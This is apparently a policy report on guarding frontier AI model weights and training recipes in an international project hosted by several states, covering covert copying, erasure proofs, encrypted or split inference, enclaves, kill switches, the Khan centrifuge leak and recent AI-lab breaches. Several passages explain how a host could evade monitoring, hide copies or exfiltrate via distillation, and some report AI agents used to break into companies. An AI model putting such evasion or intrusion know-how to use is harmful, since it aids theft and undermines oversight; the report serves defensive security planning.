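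Resident inspectors could notice a new cable or an unexplained drive, but they would need to watch without a break. If a fire alarm cleared the building for an hour, the host could copy 4.5 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second, enough for four complete copies of the model. Nuclear inspectors could measure the plutonium again when they returned, but the inspectors of an AI site could not detect copying this way because the original weights would still be there.

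The members could agree by treaty to treat any unexplained loss of observation as equivalent to seizing the site, which would restore some of the clear warning that the board wanted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. But cameras also fail and buildings catch fire by accident. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the host copies the weights, and that monitoring would catch half of such attempts but also produce one false alarm every two years. Only about one alarm in twenty would then be real. Few governments would break up a valuable project on those odds, and a host that knew this could present a real theft as another equipment failure.

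Scher and Thiergart, who favoured a few monitored locations, added that security there would have to satisfy other countries and withstand insiders, including the AI developer itself. This standard is demanding because foreign officials would need to inspect defences that the host would normally keep secret. Scher and Thiergart wanted substantial investment to begin early because they doubted that existing chips were secure enough against states.

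They had more confidence in methods that rely on people. They thought governments could set up whistleblower programmes with guaranteed asylum, and arrange for inspectors to interview staff, in less than a year. These methods can expose a plot that many employees know about, but they would work less well if a host's intelligence service did the copying with two or three officers who had never worked for the project. Hardware that destroys its keys when someone opens it might make the copying harder, but it would have to withstand a government with plenty of time and privacy.

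### Why deletion is hard to prove

If the members suspected a host of taking copies, they might demand that it delete them. They would also need copies deleted when a member left the project or a shared run of the model ended. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here too, because the IAEA can end its checks on material once the owner has used it up or diluted it beyond practical recovery.

Computer scientists have developed proofs of erasure for individual devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the usual method, in which an inspector fills the device's memory with random data and then has it compute an answer from that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a one-terabyte drive that still holds 10 gigabytes of the old weights has no room for 10 gigabytes of the random data and cannot reliably compute the right answer.

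The device could cheat by asking another computer to store the data and compute the answer. Most designs therefore assume that the device is cut off from other computers during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that complete isolation is unnecessary if communication with the other computer is slow enough. The methods also differ in how much they erase. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares a formally proven method that clears the whole memory with one that needs less computation but clears only a small part.

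The simple version of the test would be slow in a data centre. If the centre had 100,000 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, sending enough random data to fill them over a 10-gigabit connection would take almost nine months, and filling the storage drives would add to that. Inspectors could bring the data with them or use a method that sends less.

But even a perfect proof covers only the device that the host presents for testing. A host could pass the test on every machine in the building while keeping a copy of the full model on a drive in a ministry safe. An honest host could not prove that no such drive exists, so it could not conclusively clear itself if the other members suspected it of copying. Their suspicion could last even after the machines were no longer in use.

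### Recognising a copy from its use

The other members might still detect the copy when the host used it. Rinberg and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare answers from an unknown service with answers from a known model. With enough answers, an investigator could often tell whether the two models were the same. If the host sold access to a copied model under another name, the other members could buy access and run the test. The result would be less certain if the host had trained the copy further, because that changes its answers.

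If a government used the model only in secret, investigators would have no answers to test. Scher and Thiergart warned that AI development and cyber operations, two key uses of an advanced model, may be difficult to detect. Both would be useful to a government with a stolen copy. The victim of a cyberattack sees the intrusion but usually not the model that helped plan it. Eight chips in an office basement might be enough to run the model.

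Using the copy across a whole economy would be harder to hide because it would take many chips and produce visible results. The other members might notice that the host's companies or laboratories had suddenly improved. The host could attribute the improvement to its own researchers, or to what its staff had learned legitimately in the project. It would be allowed to use the shared model for some purposes, so answers that resembled the model's would be weak evidence of copying. Spies or defectors might confirm whether the host had taken a copy, but perhaps only after it had gained most of the benefit.

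### How international law treats secret access

Discovering that a copy had been taken would not guarantee a legal remedy. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) considers a government that secretly enters another's computer systems and takes model weights. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access violates the victim's sovereignty. Most Western and like-minded states see a violation only if there is physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Copying weights causes none of these in the ordinary sense, because the system keeps working.

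Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention, which copying is even less likely to breach. The United States has avoided a clear position. These positions leave both countries' intelligence services freer to act, but both countries would lack a clear legal basis for countermeasures if another state copied their models. They could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

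Kurosaki's analysis concerns intrusions from abroad. A host entering a building on its own soil would have an even easier defence, since sovereignty is normally a reason for others to stay out. The members would therefore have to write a ban on copying into the project's treaty. The treaty could make copying a breach whether or not it caused damage, give the sites an immunity like that of embassies, and set the penalty in advance. The other members would still have to show that the host had broken the rule.

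### What a host would choose

Most hosts that wanted the model would do better to copy it than to seize the site. A seizure would cause an immediate crisis, end the host's share of later models, and possibly cut off its supply of new chips. A host that copied the model would still receive everything else the project produced, and it could copy the next version too.

A host risks much less by secretly taking a copy than by seizing a facility. Suppose a copy is worth 1 unit to the host and the penalty for discovery is 5. The host keeps the copy even if the others find out, so the penalty deters it only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the value of the copy. A seizure is certain to be discovered, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Governments have also tended to treat spying as less serious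 than open force. Kurosaki recalls that after hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency in 2015, a former head of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work".

Seizure would still appeal to a host that wanted to stop the others from using the site, or that needed its chips for work too large to hide. Such a host could copy the model first and seize the site months later. The seizure would then alert the other members only after the host had used the model to prepare, and the "year or more" that the 1946 board had counted on might be over before they knew it had begun.

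A secret copy would matter little if every member already had the latest version. If the weights were kept at one site or could be unlocked only by a quorum of members, a secret copy would give the host an advantage that the others could not see and so would not try to offset. With a quorum, the host might already be running the model while the others were still debating whether to unlock it.

Suspicion could lead more hosts to copy the weights. Each host would know that its rivals had the same opportunity and that nobody could prove they hadn't taken it, so it might make a copy as a precaution. If all the hosts did so, they would be roughly equal again, each with a secret full copy, and only the members without a site would still need the quorum's permission.

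## Whether weights can be protected while they run on a host state's soil

Dividing the key protects a model only until the members unlock it to use it. To run the model on a host's soil without giving the host readable weights, they could compute on weights that stay encrypted, place different parts of the model in different countries, or rely on hardware that the host cannot open. They could also prepare to destroy the chips after a seizure.

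### Computing on shared weights

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the others' inputs. Each site holds random-looking shares of the weights, like the shares of a key, but the sites never combine them.

Suppose two sites want to combine a weight of 5 with an input of 3, again counting modulo 17. Site A's share of the weight is 12 and site B's is 10, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. Their shares of the input are 9 and 11. To add the weight and the input, each site adds its own two shares. Both get 21, or 4 modulo 17, and the total is 8.

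Multiplication takes more work because it mixes shares from different sites. A dealer prepares for it by choosing two random numbers, here 4 and 6, and giving each site shares of both numbers and of their product, which is 7 modulo 17.

| | True value | Site A's share | Site B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Input | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| First random number | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Second random number | 6 | 2 | 4 |
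| Product of the random numbers | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Weight times input | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The sites then follow three steps:

1. They use their shares to reveal the weight minus the first random number, which is 1, and the input minus the second, which is 14 modulo 17. These differences disclose nothing while the random numbers stay secret.
2. They rewrite the product they want as (4 + 1) × (6 + 14), which expands to 7 + (1 × 6) + (14 × 4) + (1 × 14).
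3. Each site works out its share of that sum from its shares of 7, 6 and 4, and site A adds the last term, which both sites know. They get 6 and 9, which add up to 15.

A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. The sites can exchange many differences in one message, but they can't start a step that depends on an earlier result until they have that result.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first test on a model with 7 billion parameters took three parties about five minutes per token, and that most tests use much smaller models. Newer systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers, each with one graphics chip, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds and on 16 tokens in 6.2 seconds. A model makes one such pass for every token it writes, so an answer would probably still take several seconds per token. The 64-token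 pass also used up 160 gigabytes of material from the dealer, which would take about two minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection.

Distance would add much more delay. The timings in *FuseFSS* imply that even BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million parameters, needs around 1,100 exchanges one after another. If each exchange between countries took 150 milliseconds, the waiting alone would take nearly three minutes, compared with just over a second for the whole calculation in the laboratory.

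A host that seized its site would get only its own shares. But *FuseFSS* assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares. A dealer who colluded with either server could also uncover the secrets. Adding parties makes collusion harder but slows the computation. In a test on a very small network, *Federated Inference* (2026) reported times of 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, excluding network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes trials with up to 63 parties, though on servers with only 64 gigabytes of memory each.

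### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a single site do all the computing on data it cannot read. In CKKS, the scheme most language-model researchers use, one encrypted block holds thousands of numbers in separate slots. The site can add or multiply two blocks slot by slot, or rotate a block, which shifts every number by the same number of slots.

These three operations are enough for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a model. Suppose a block contains the inputs 4 and 5, and the corresponding weights are 2 and 3. Multiplying slot by slot gives 8 and 15. Rotating that result by one place gives 15 and 8, and adding the rotated and unrotated blocks gives the required sum, 23, in both slots. The site does all this without seeing the values of the encrypted numbers.

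Each multiplication reduces the number of further multiplications a block can undergo. When none are left, the site has to refresh the block with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. CKKS also cannot directly compute some functions that models use, such as exponentials, so programmers approximate them with polynomials.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating each token under encryption took just under 100 seconds with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. An Nvidia H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so it could read the model's 16 gigabytes of unencrypted weights in about 5 milliseconds. Encryption therefore makes the model up to about 20,000 times slower. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would take about three and a half hours per token, and a 500-token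 answer would take over two months.

A model reads a prompt faster per token than it generates text because it processes the whole prompt at once. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

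Encrypted models have become faster quickly. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the time to run an encrypted BERT-base fell from about ten minutes with an earlier system to 66 seconds in *Cerium* (2025) and then to 24.6 seconds in *TurboFHE*. But even if researchers made encrypted models ten times faster every year, removing a 20,000-fold slowdown would take more than four years.

These systems are also unsuited to a joint project because they encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues expressly leave the weights unprotected, so a host running their system would already have the model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes the alternative of encrypting the weights. The model's intermediate results would then be encrypted too, so nearly every multiplication would combine two encrypted blocks, which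 takes longer than multiplying an encrypted block by unencrypted numbers.

Encrypted weights would also be far larger. With the settings You et al. used in one benchmark, a block of 32,768 numbers can take up about 23 megabytes, or 700 bytes per number. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would grow to about 700 terabytes, although a site could store the blocks in a smaller form and refresh them when needed.

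The members would hold the decryption key in shares and decrypt each answer together. The same key would also decrypt the weights, so a host could submit a block of encrypted weights and present it as an answer. The members would therefore need proof that each block came from the agreed calculation, which would require more computation.

### Placing layers in different countries

A much faster method is to divide the model among countries. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. If the one-terabyte model had 100 layers, five countries could each hold 20 of them, or 200 gigabytes. To produce a token, the first site would run its layers and send the result to the second, and so on until the fifth site chose the token and returned it to the first.

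This would make weights divisible again. A host that seized its site would get one fifth of the layers and could not run the model with them alone. The other members could not run it with the remaining four fifths either. To restore it, they would need spare copies of every layer, encrypted and stored in several countries, with a key that only a quorum could rebuild. After a seizure, they could unlock the missing layers and load them at another site.

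The main drawback is delay. If each of the five links took 30 milliseconds, every token would spend 150 milliseconds in transit. A model cannot start a token until the previous one is finished, so a conversation could produce at most about seven tokens a second (1 ÷ 0.15). Computing time would slow it further.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) measured the speed of a 7-billion-parameter model split between two sites. A round trip took 80 to 85 milliseconds, and the system produced 7.8 to 10.9 tokens a second. The system was also made to guess several tokens ahead and check them in one trip. This gained only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip on average because most guesses were wrong, though the gain was sometimes much larger for predictable text such as code.

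Seven tokens a second is about as fast as most people read, but it would slow long automated tasks. The hacking tests described earlier had a budget of 10 million tokens, which would take 17 days to generate one after another at that speed. A government defending itself against a cyberattack might not be able to wait that long.

Many conversations can run in parallel, however, because each site can work on others while one token travels. Cunningham's model sent about 8 kilobytes between sites per token. At that size, a ten-gigabit link could carry around 150,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 20,000 conversations at seven tokens a second each. A frontier model would probably send more data per token. The links would also have to be exempt from any tight limit on outgoing data, and two hosts who conspired could use them to exchange layers.

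Dividing the layers equally also conflicts with Forethought's proposal to place half of the project's computing power in the United States, which is meant to make the plan acceptable there. Each layer of a typical model does about the same amount of work on each token, so American chips could do half the work only if they ran half the layers. If they ran a fifth of the layers, many of the chips would be idle unless the project gave them other tasks, such as experiments.

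The hosts might also learn what the other members asked, so a foreign ministry might not want to send its questions through four other countries. In Cunningham's experiments, an attacker who saw the numbers passing between sites could recover about 59 per cent of the tokens when the model was split after two layers, and about 35 per cent when it was split after eight.

### Changing the layers so that stolen pieces do not fit

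A thief could steal one country's layers this year and another's next year until they had the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against this developed at Pluralis Research, a company that works on training models across many separate computers. The method keeps changing the layers without changing what the whole model does.

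In a simple model with two layers, the first might multiply its input by 6 and the second by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The sites holding the layers could double the 6 to 12 and halve the 5 to 2.5 without changing the result. But a thief who copied the first number before the change and the second after it would get 15. In a real model, the sites use a large random matrix instead of a factor of two. One site applies the matrix to its weights, the next applies the inverse, and both then delete the matrix.

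Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two models with up to about a billion parameters and found almost no effect on the output. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the running time and 10 per cent to the memory used. The method also works during training, where it added 1.6 per cent to the time. No participant would ever need to hold the whole model, even when training ended. This would remove a gap in Forethought's plan, in which members can encrypt the weights only after someone has produced them.

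Training across countries would need fast links, though. If a project trained on 20 trillion tokens and each site sent 8 kilobytes per token to the next, a ten-gigabit link would take about four years to carry the data. The members would need links many times faster or a way to compress the data.

Long and colleagues ran their tests on a single machine and assumed that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. A host state might control a fifth or half of them. It could also save a copy of its own layers each time they changed, so it would always have a version that matched whatever it stole. It would still have to take the other four pieces from the same 30-second period, which would require well-timed operations in four countries.

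The method also has a safety drawback because, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, it prevents people from inspecting the full weights or disabling a harmful model. The members could still test the model's answers, but researchers would need every host to cooperate to study its internal workings.

### Retraining the missing layers

A host with one fifth of a model could try to train the other four fifths itself. Long and colleagues tested a related attack, in which a thief has every layer, but from different points in training. Training the mismatched layers to work together again took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

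If this held for a large model, the training run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take three months instead of five. This would restore some of the delay that the 1946 board relied on, though the board expected a "year or more". During that time the other members could unlock their spare layers and continue.

A host that seized one fifth of the layers would probably save little, since it would still have to train most of the model. Two or three hosts that pooled their layers might be missing only a few, and could perhaps replace them cheaply. A host could also record the numbers entering and leaving its site for months before a seizure, then use them to train replacements for the layers before and after its own.

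Researchers could measure this risk by deleting one fifth, two fifths and four fifths of an open-weight model's layers in turn, and training replacements with and without such recordings. The members could use the results to decide how many layers each country should hold, and which countries should not hold neighbouring layers.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts whatever leaves that area and can produce a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The members could check this report before sending their key shares directly to the enclave, which would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights inside. The host's technicians would see only encrypted data.

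Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4 to 8 per cent less text in protected mode, and that the reduction was smaller with larger inputs or more requests at once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for enclaves, whereas two earlier systems based on multi-party computation took five to eight minutes per token.

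Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current commercial enclaves. A cloud customer can partly rely on the provider's guards to keep such attackers out, but a host state would control the guards. It would also have its own laboratories and as much time as it wanted after a seizure.

### Hardware that reacts to tampering

A stronger design would put the server in a tamper-responding enclosure, which surrounds the electronics with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and erases the keys if anyone cuts or drills through it. The devices that hold the internet's root key are protected this way, but they are small and the key is only a few hundred bytes long. An AI server holds a terabyte of readable weights while it runs, needs thick power cables and cooling pipes, and sometimes breaks down. The enclosure would have to erase the chips' memory as well as the keys, and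 technicians could not repair a part without triggering it.

Gekker and colleagues ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised, tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights against theft or misuse, eighth among their ten most important priorities for AI security. Confidential computing, the use of enclaves to protect data during processing, came fourth. The rankings reflect what the experts they consulted thought was worth developing, so they are not evidence that such a module would work. Gekker and colleagues have no obvious stake in selling the module, since the interests they declared mainly concern audits, security testing and software for monitoring AI agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

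In one possible design, a secure module would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them. Prompts would go in and answers would come out through a narrow connection, but the module would have no command for exporting the weights. But a frontier model's calculations need some of the fastest chips available, so the designers would have to build a secure version of a whole AI server.

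Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious proposal. Each AI chip would share a tamper-responding enclosure with a secure processor that checks what the chip is about to do and blocks anything the rules forbid. The guarantees would be flexible because the owners could update the rules later. In a joint project, the secure processor could be set to accept new rules only if six of the nine founders signed them.

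The same processor could require a fresh licence from the quorum every day. After a seizure, the other members would stop issuing licences, and the chips would stop working within a day. The host could not prevent this by cutting the network cables, because the chips would stop unless they received a new licence. But a broken cable or a long dispute among the members would also stop them, so short licences would make the project less reliable.

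### Who could make hardware that every member trusts

All these devices require the members to trust the manufacturer instead of the host. The company that designs a secure processor, the factory that makes it, or the programmers who write its software could leave a hidden way in. Nvidia is an American company, and the US government has already ordered another American company, Anthropic, to cut off foreign users. If the United States were also a host, the other members would rely on American hardware to protect the weights from the American government.

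The founding countries in Forethought's proposal include four from the chip supply chain, but not Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are mostly made. The members could publish the chip design for each government's engineers to check, post inspectors at the factory, and take finished chips apart. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips had been altered, examining 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But eight chips can hold the whole model, and if the host had altered only eight, the same inspection would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. The host would still have to arrange for the model to run on the altered chips.

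Two rival countries could each supply a secure processor for the same server, which would release the decryption key only if both processors authorized it. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to unlock the weights. The AI chip is harder to duplicate in this way because it has to work on unencrypted weights, so a flaw in that chip alone could expose them.

If each country ran only its own layers of the model, inside enclaves, a host that broke into its enclave would get only one fifth of the model. The hardware would then only need to be good enough to make theft from several countries at once very difficult. For a frontier model, combining divided layers with enclaves looks more practical than the other methods, provided that the members can accept slow responses.

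### Kill switches

Members could also try to disable the hardware that a host would need to run a seized model. Forethought's plan includes kill switches for this purpose, and the leaders of every founding country could use them against a takeover by the United States.

If any one founder could use the switches alone, no group of allies could block a response to a seizure. But any founder could also shut down the project by mistake or as a threat. If each of the nine had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be nearly 9 per cent. Hackers who gained control of a switch could do the same. Requiring a quorum would reduce these risks but slow the response.

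In a variant from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, each member could destroy only the chips it owns, which would limit the damage from misuse but give weaker protection against a seizure. Suppose a data centre in the United States has 100,000 chips, of which the United States owns 52,000 and the other eight founders own 6,000 each. If one of those eight wrongly destroyed its chips, only 6 per cent of the total would be lost, and that founder would bear the loss itself, so it would have good reason to be careful. But if all eight destroyed their chips in response to a seizure, the United States would still have its own 52,000.

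In either version, the switch has to work after soldiers have entered the building. A host could block a remote signal or remove the device that receives it. An expiring licence or a destructive device inside each chip's enclosure would be more reliable, but both again depend on who makes the hardware.

Kill switches can deny the host computing power, but they cannot recall a copy of the weights, which the host could run on other chips on its territory. On the figures given earlier, the United States may have the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, so losing 48,000 would reduce its total by about 0.3 per cent. A host with few chips of its own would lose a much larger share. The switches would be most useful if enclaves or divided layers had kept the host from obtaining a complete copy.

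The table summarises the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| Method | What a seizing host obtains | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Its own shares, useless unless it conspires with others | Several seconds per pass with 8 billion parameters and nearby servers, and far more between countries | Research systems, mostly for small models |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Encrypted weights it cannot read | More than the roughly 100 seconds per token measured with plain weights and 8 billion parameters | Research systems that mainly protect prompts |
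| Layers in different countries | Its own layers, and perhaps a start on retraining the rest | At most about seven tokens a second per conversation with 150 milliseconds of delay | Working on small models, with changing layers tested only in simulation |
| Commercial enclaves | The whole model, if it defeats the hardware | 4 to 8 per cent less output | On sale, but not secure against a host with physical access |
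| Secure weight modules and flexible guarantees | Nothing readable if the enclosure works, the whole model if it fails | Unknown, and probably high because of new hardware and inspections | Proposals, with similar protection on sale for small devices |
| Kill switches, Forethought's version | Any copy already made, but no working project chips | Risk of a mistaken or hostile shutdown | Proposal |
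| Kill switches, Finnveden's variant | Any copy already made, and the chips it owns | Each member's own chips, if it uses the switch | Proposal |

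## Whether training recipes can be kept secret when the weights are locked

Even perfect locks on the weights would not protect the project's training recipe, which can also be copied. A member that knew the recipe and had enough chips could build the next model alone, without a share of any key.

### Why a quorum cannot guard working knowledge

Once training ends, only machines need to read the weights, but people use the recipe every day. An engineer fixing an unstable training run needs the code, the records of earlier failures and perhaps advice from a colleague who has seen the problem before. If six of nine governments had to approve every time someone opened a file, the work would stop. The members could require a quorum to open old versions, but staff from several countries would need ready access to the current one. Those staff would still remember what they had read after the key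 shares were refreshed.

The recipe is also small. A million lines of code at 40 bytes each take up 40 megabytes. The cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by six months, but it would let that much code out in about ten minutes. The most valuable part may be a single sentence, such as a warning that a promising method fails in large models. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that such knowledge helps a rival by ruling out approaches that don't work, settling design choices early, and letting the rival take steps in parallel that it would otherwise take in sequence.

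A training recipe is spread across code, chat messages, meeting notes and people's memories, so inspectors could not list every copy, let alone prove that all of them had been deleted.

### How a centrifuge design left the Netherlands

The closest historical test is uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that concentrates the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel and, with further enrichment, for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1971 to develop centrifuges together. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes how the company came to operate a plant in each country, at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau, under a joint committee of the three governments that decides by consensus. A partner that seized its own plant would have gained little advantage over the other two, similar to the balance the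 1946 board intended.

The weak point was FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did centrifuge research under contract. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there from 1972 to 1975. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, saw secret material at Khan's home and warned about him. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job.

According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, investigators had long assumed that Khan took the technology of the CNOR, SNOR and G-2 centrifuges. A secret Dutch report of July 1979 said he had also had access to a fourth, the 4-M, while it was under development. The G-2 was a German design, so a leak in the Netherlands exposed German secrets too. If the partners had worked separately, a spy in Amsterdam could have taken only Dutch work.

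The partners learned of this late. In June 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister said the joint committee had just discussed allegations that a foreigner had gained access to secret information through his job. The following January, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breaches. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, neither confirmed nor denied the delay, but said she had made her concern "very clear" to her Dutch counterpart (Hansard, 1980).

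The Dutch parliament received a heavily censored report on Khan in February 1980. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, part of Kernenergie in Nederland's chronicle of Dutch nuclear power, quotes the report's conclusion that investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, though they thought it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him. The public version did not mention the 4-M. According to the chronicle, when prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry in 1981, they issued no arrest warrant because they could not have had Khan extradited.

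In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported diplomats as saying that equipment shown to inspectors in Libya clearly came from the designs of Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate. By then the design had been out of its owners' control for almost thirty years. Urenco's plants had lost nothing that an inspector could count, and the balance between the three host countries was intact.

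### Machines that their operators may not open

The governments later separated the knowledge of how to build centrifuges from the job of running them. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) now owns the classified know-how and makes the machines. Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of ETC when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote. The two companies operate their plants as "black boxes", running the centrifuges without access to the technology inside. The Treaty of Cardiff, which the three Urenco governments and France signed in 2005, treats information built into the equipment as classified, along with documents and drawings.

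This arrangement let Urenco open a plant in New Mexico in 2010 without giving its operators the design. There were exceptions, which Hibbs and Rengifo call "gray" areas. ETC had to share some secrets with a small number of American regulators, who wanted assurance that the plant was safe, and with some of the people building the centrifuges.

An AI project could copy much of this. One organisation would train the models and deliver them in sealed servers, and host countries would supply the power and guards and receive the answers. The operators would never see the training code, because they would not need it to run a finished model. Safety testers would be a grey area, like the nuclear regulators, because they might need to know what data went into a model to judge its dangers.

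But black boxes hide a design from operators, and Khan worked on the development side. He would have seen the same drawings even if every centrifuge in Almelo had been sealed. An AI project has the same weakness at its training site, where the code and data have to be in use. A host could also break the seals after seizing a facility. The United States could open the centrifuges in New Mexico if it was prepared to break a treaty with its allies. The arrangement has worked among friendly governments, but that is little evidence that it would work with hostile ones.

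### Documents, recruits and office chat

AI companies have already lost parts of their recipes through staff. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as thousands of pages about Google's AI technology. The indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, alleges that he uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, after pasting their contents into a note-taking app and converting the notes to PDFs. It also alleges that he had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be in the office. Google confronted him about some of the uploads in December 2023, and he said he had no intention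 of leaving the company.

Ding had copied files, which gave prosecutors evidence to show a jury. Knowledge that moves with a new employee is harder to pursue. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of using a recruit to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI replied that nothing connected it to any misuse of secrets by xAI's former employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good in June, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* reports that she found xAI had equated asking a candidate about past experience with obtaining secrets. The ruling leaves open whether anything of value moved to OpenAI. A company may benefit from the experience of an engineer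 it hires, and a court will want evidence of more than that.

Spoken information can also leak. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* describes a thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI said it had no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. He has not been convicted, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

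Later that month the cybersecurity company Cathedral claimed to have broken into Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) follows a Washington Post article based on Cathedral's own report. Cathedral's AI agents found flaws in ordinary sales and personnel management software, and from there reached meeting transcripts, salaries and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed.

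The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said that nobody had reached its code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security to the US government, so an alarming report promotes its business. But Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have done much better.

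According to thezvi, both OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their building on Slack. A company can keep its weights behind several layers of defence while its researchers discuss training methods in a program that thousands of other businesses use. Those messages are an obvious place to look for a training recipe, though neither side has shown how much of one they would reveal.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its code. Researchers from Hacktron AI used Claude to take over an employee's ChatGPT account and reached OpenAI's code repository in under 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae, so the attempt would have been cheap for a government or a rival company.

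Knowledge of a company's habits can also help someone reach a model. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 included a contractor, but they still had to find the model. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed its location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

### Learning from a model's answers

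A rival may not need the weights or the recipe. It can use **distillation**, which means sending a better model a large number of questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The result is usually weaker than the original, but the rival gets many of the abilities without learning how the original developer produced them.

Suppose a member government collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. They would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens, the output price thezvi lists for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. At four bytes per token, the answers would take up 8 gigabytes, which could leave the building in a day and a half even under the tightest cap on outgoing data. This could happen while the quorum, the sealed servers and the divided layers all worked as designed, because the model is run to give people answers.

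The project could limit how much each member asks and look for suspicious patterns. But a government with thousands of officials using the model for legitimate work could save the answers they received and spread its questions over many accounts.

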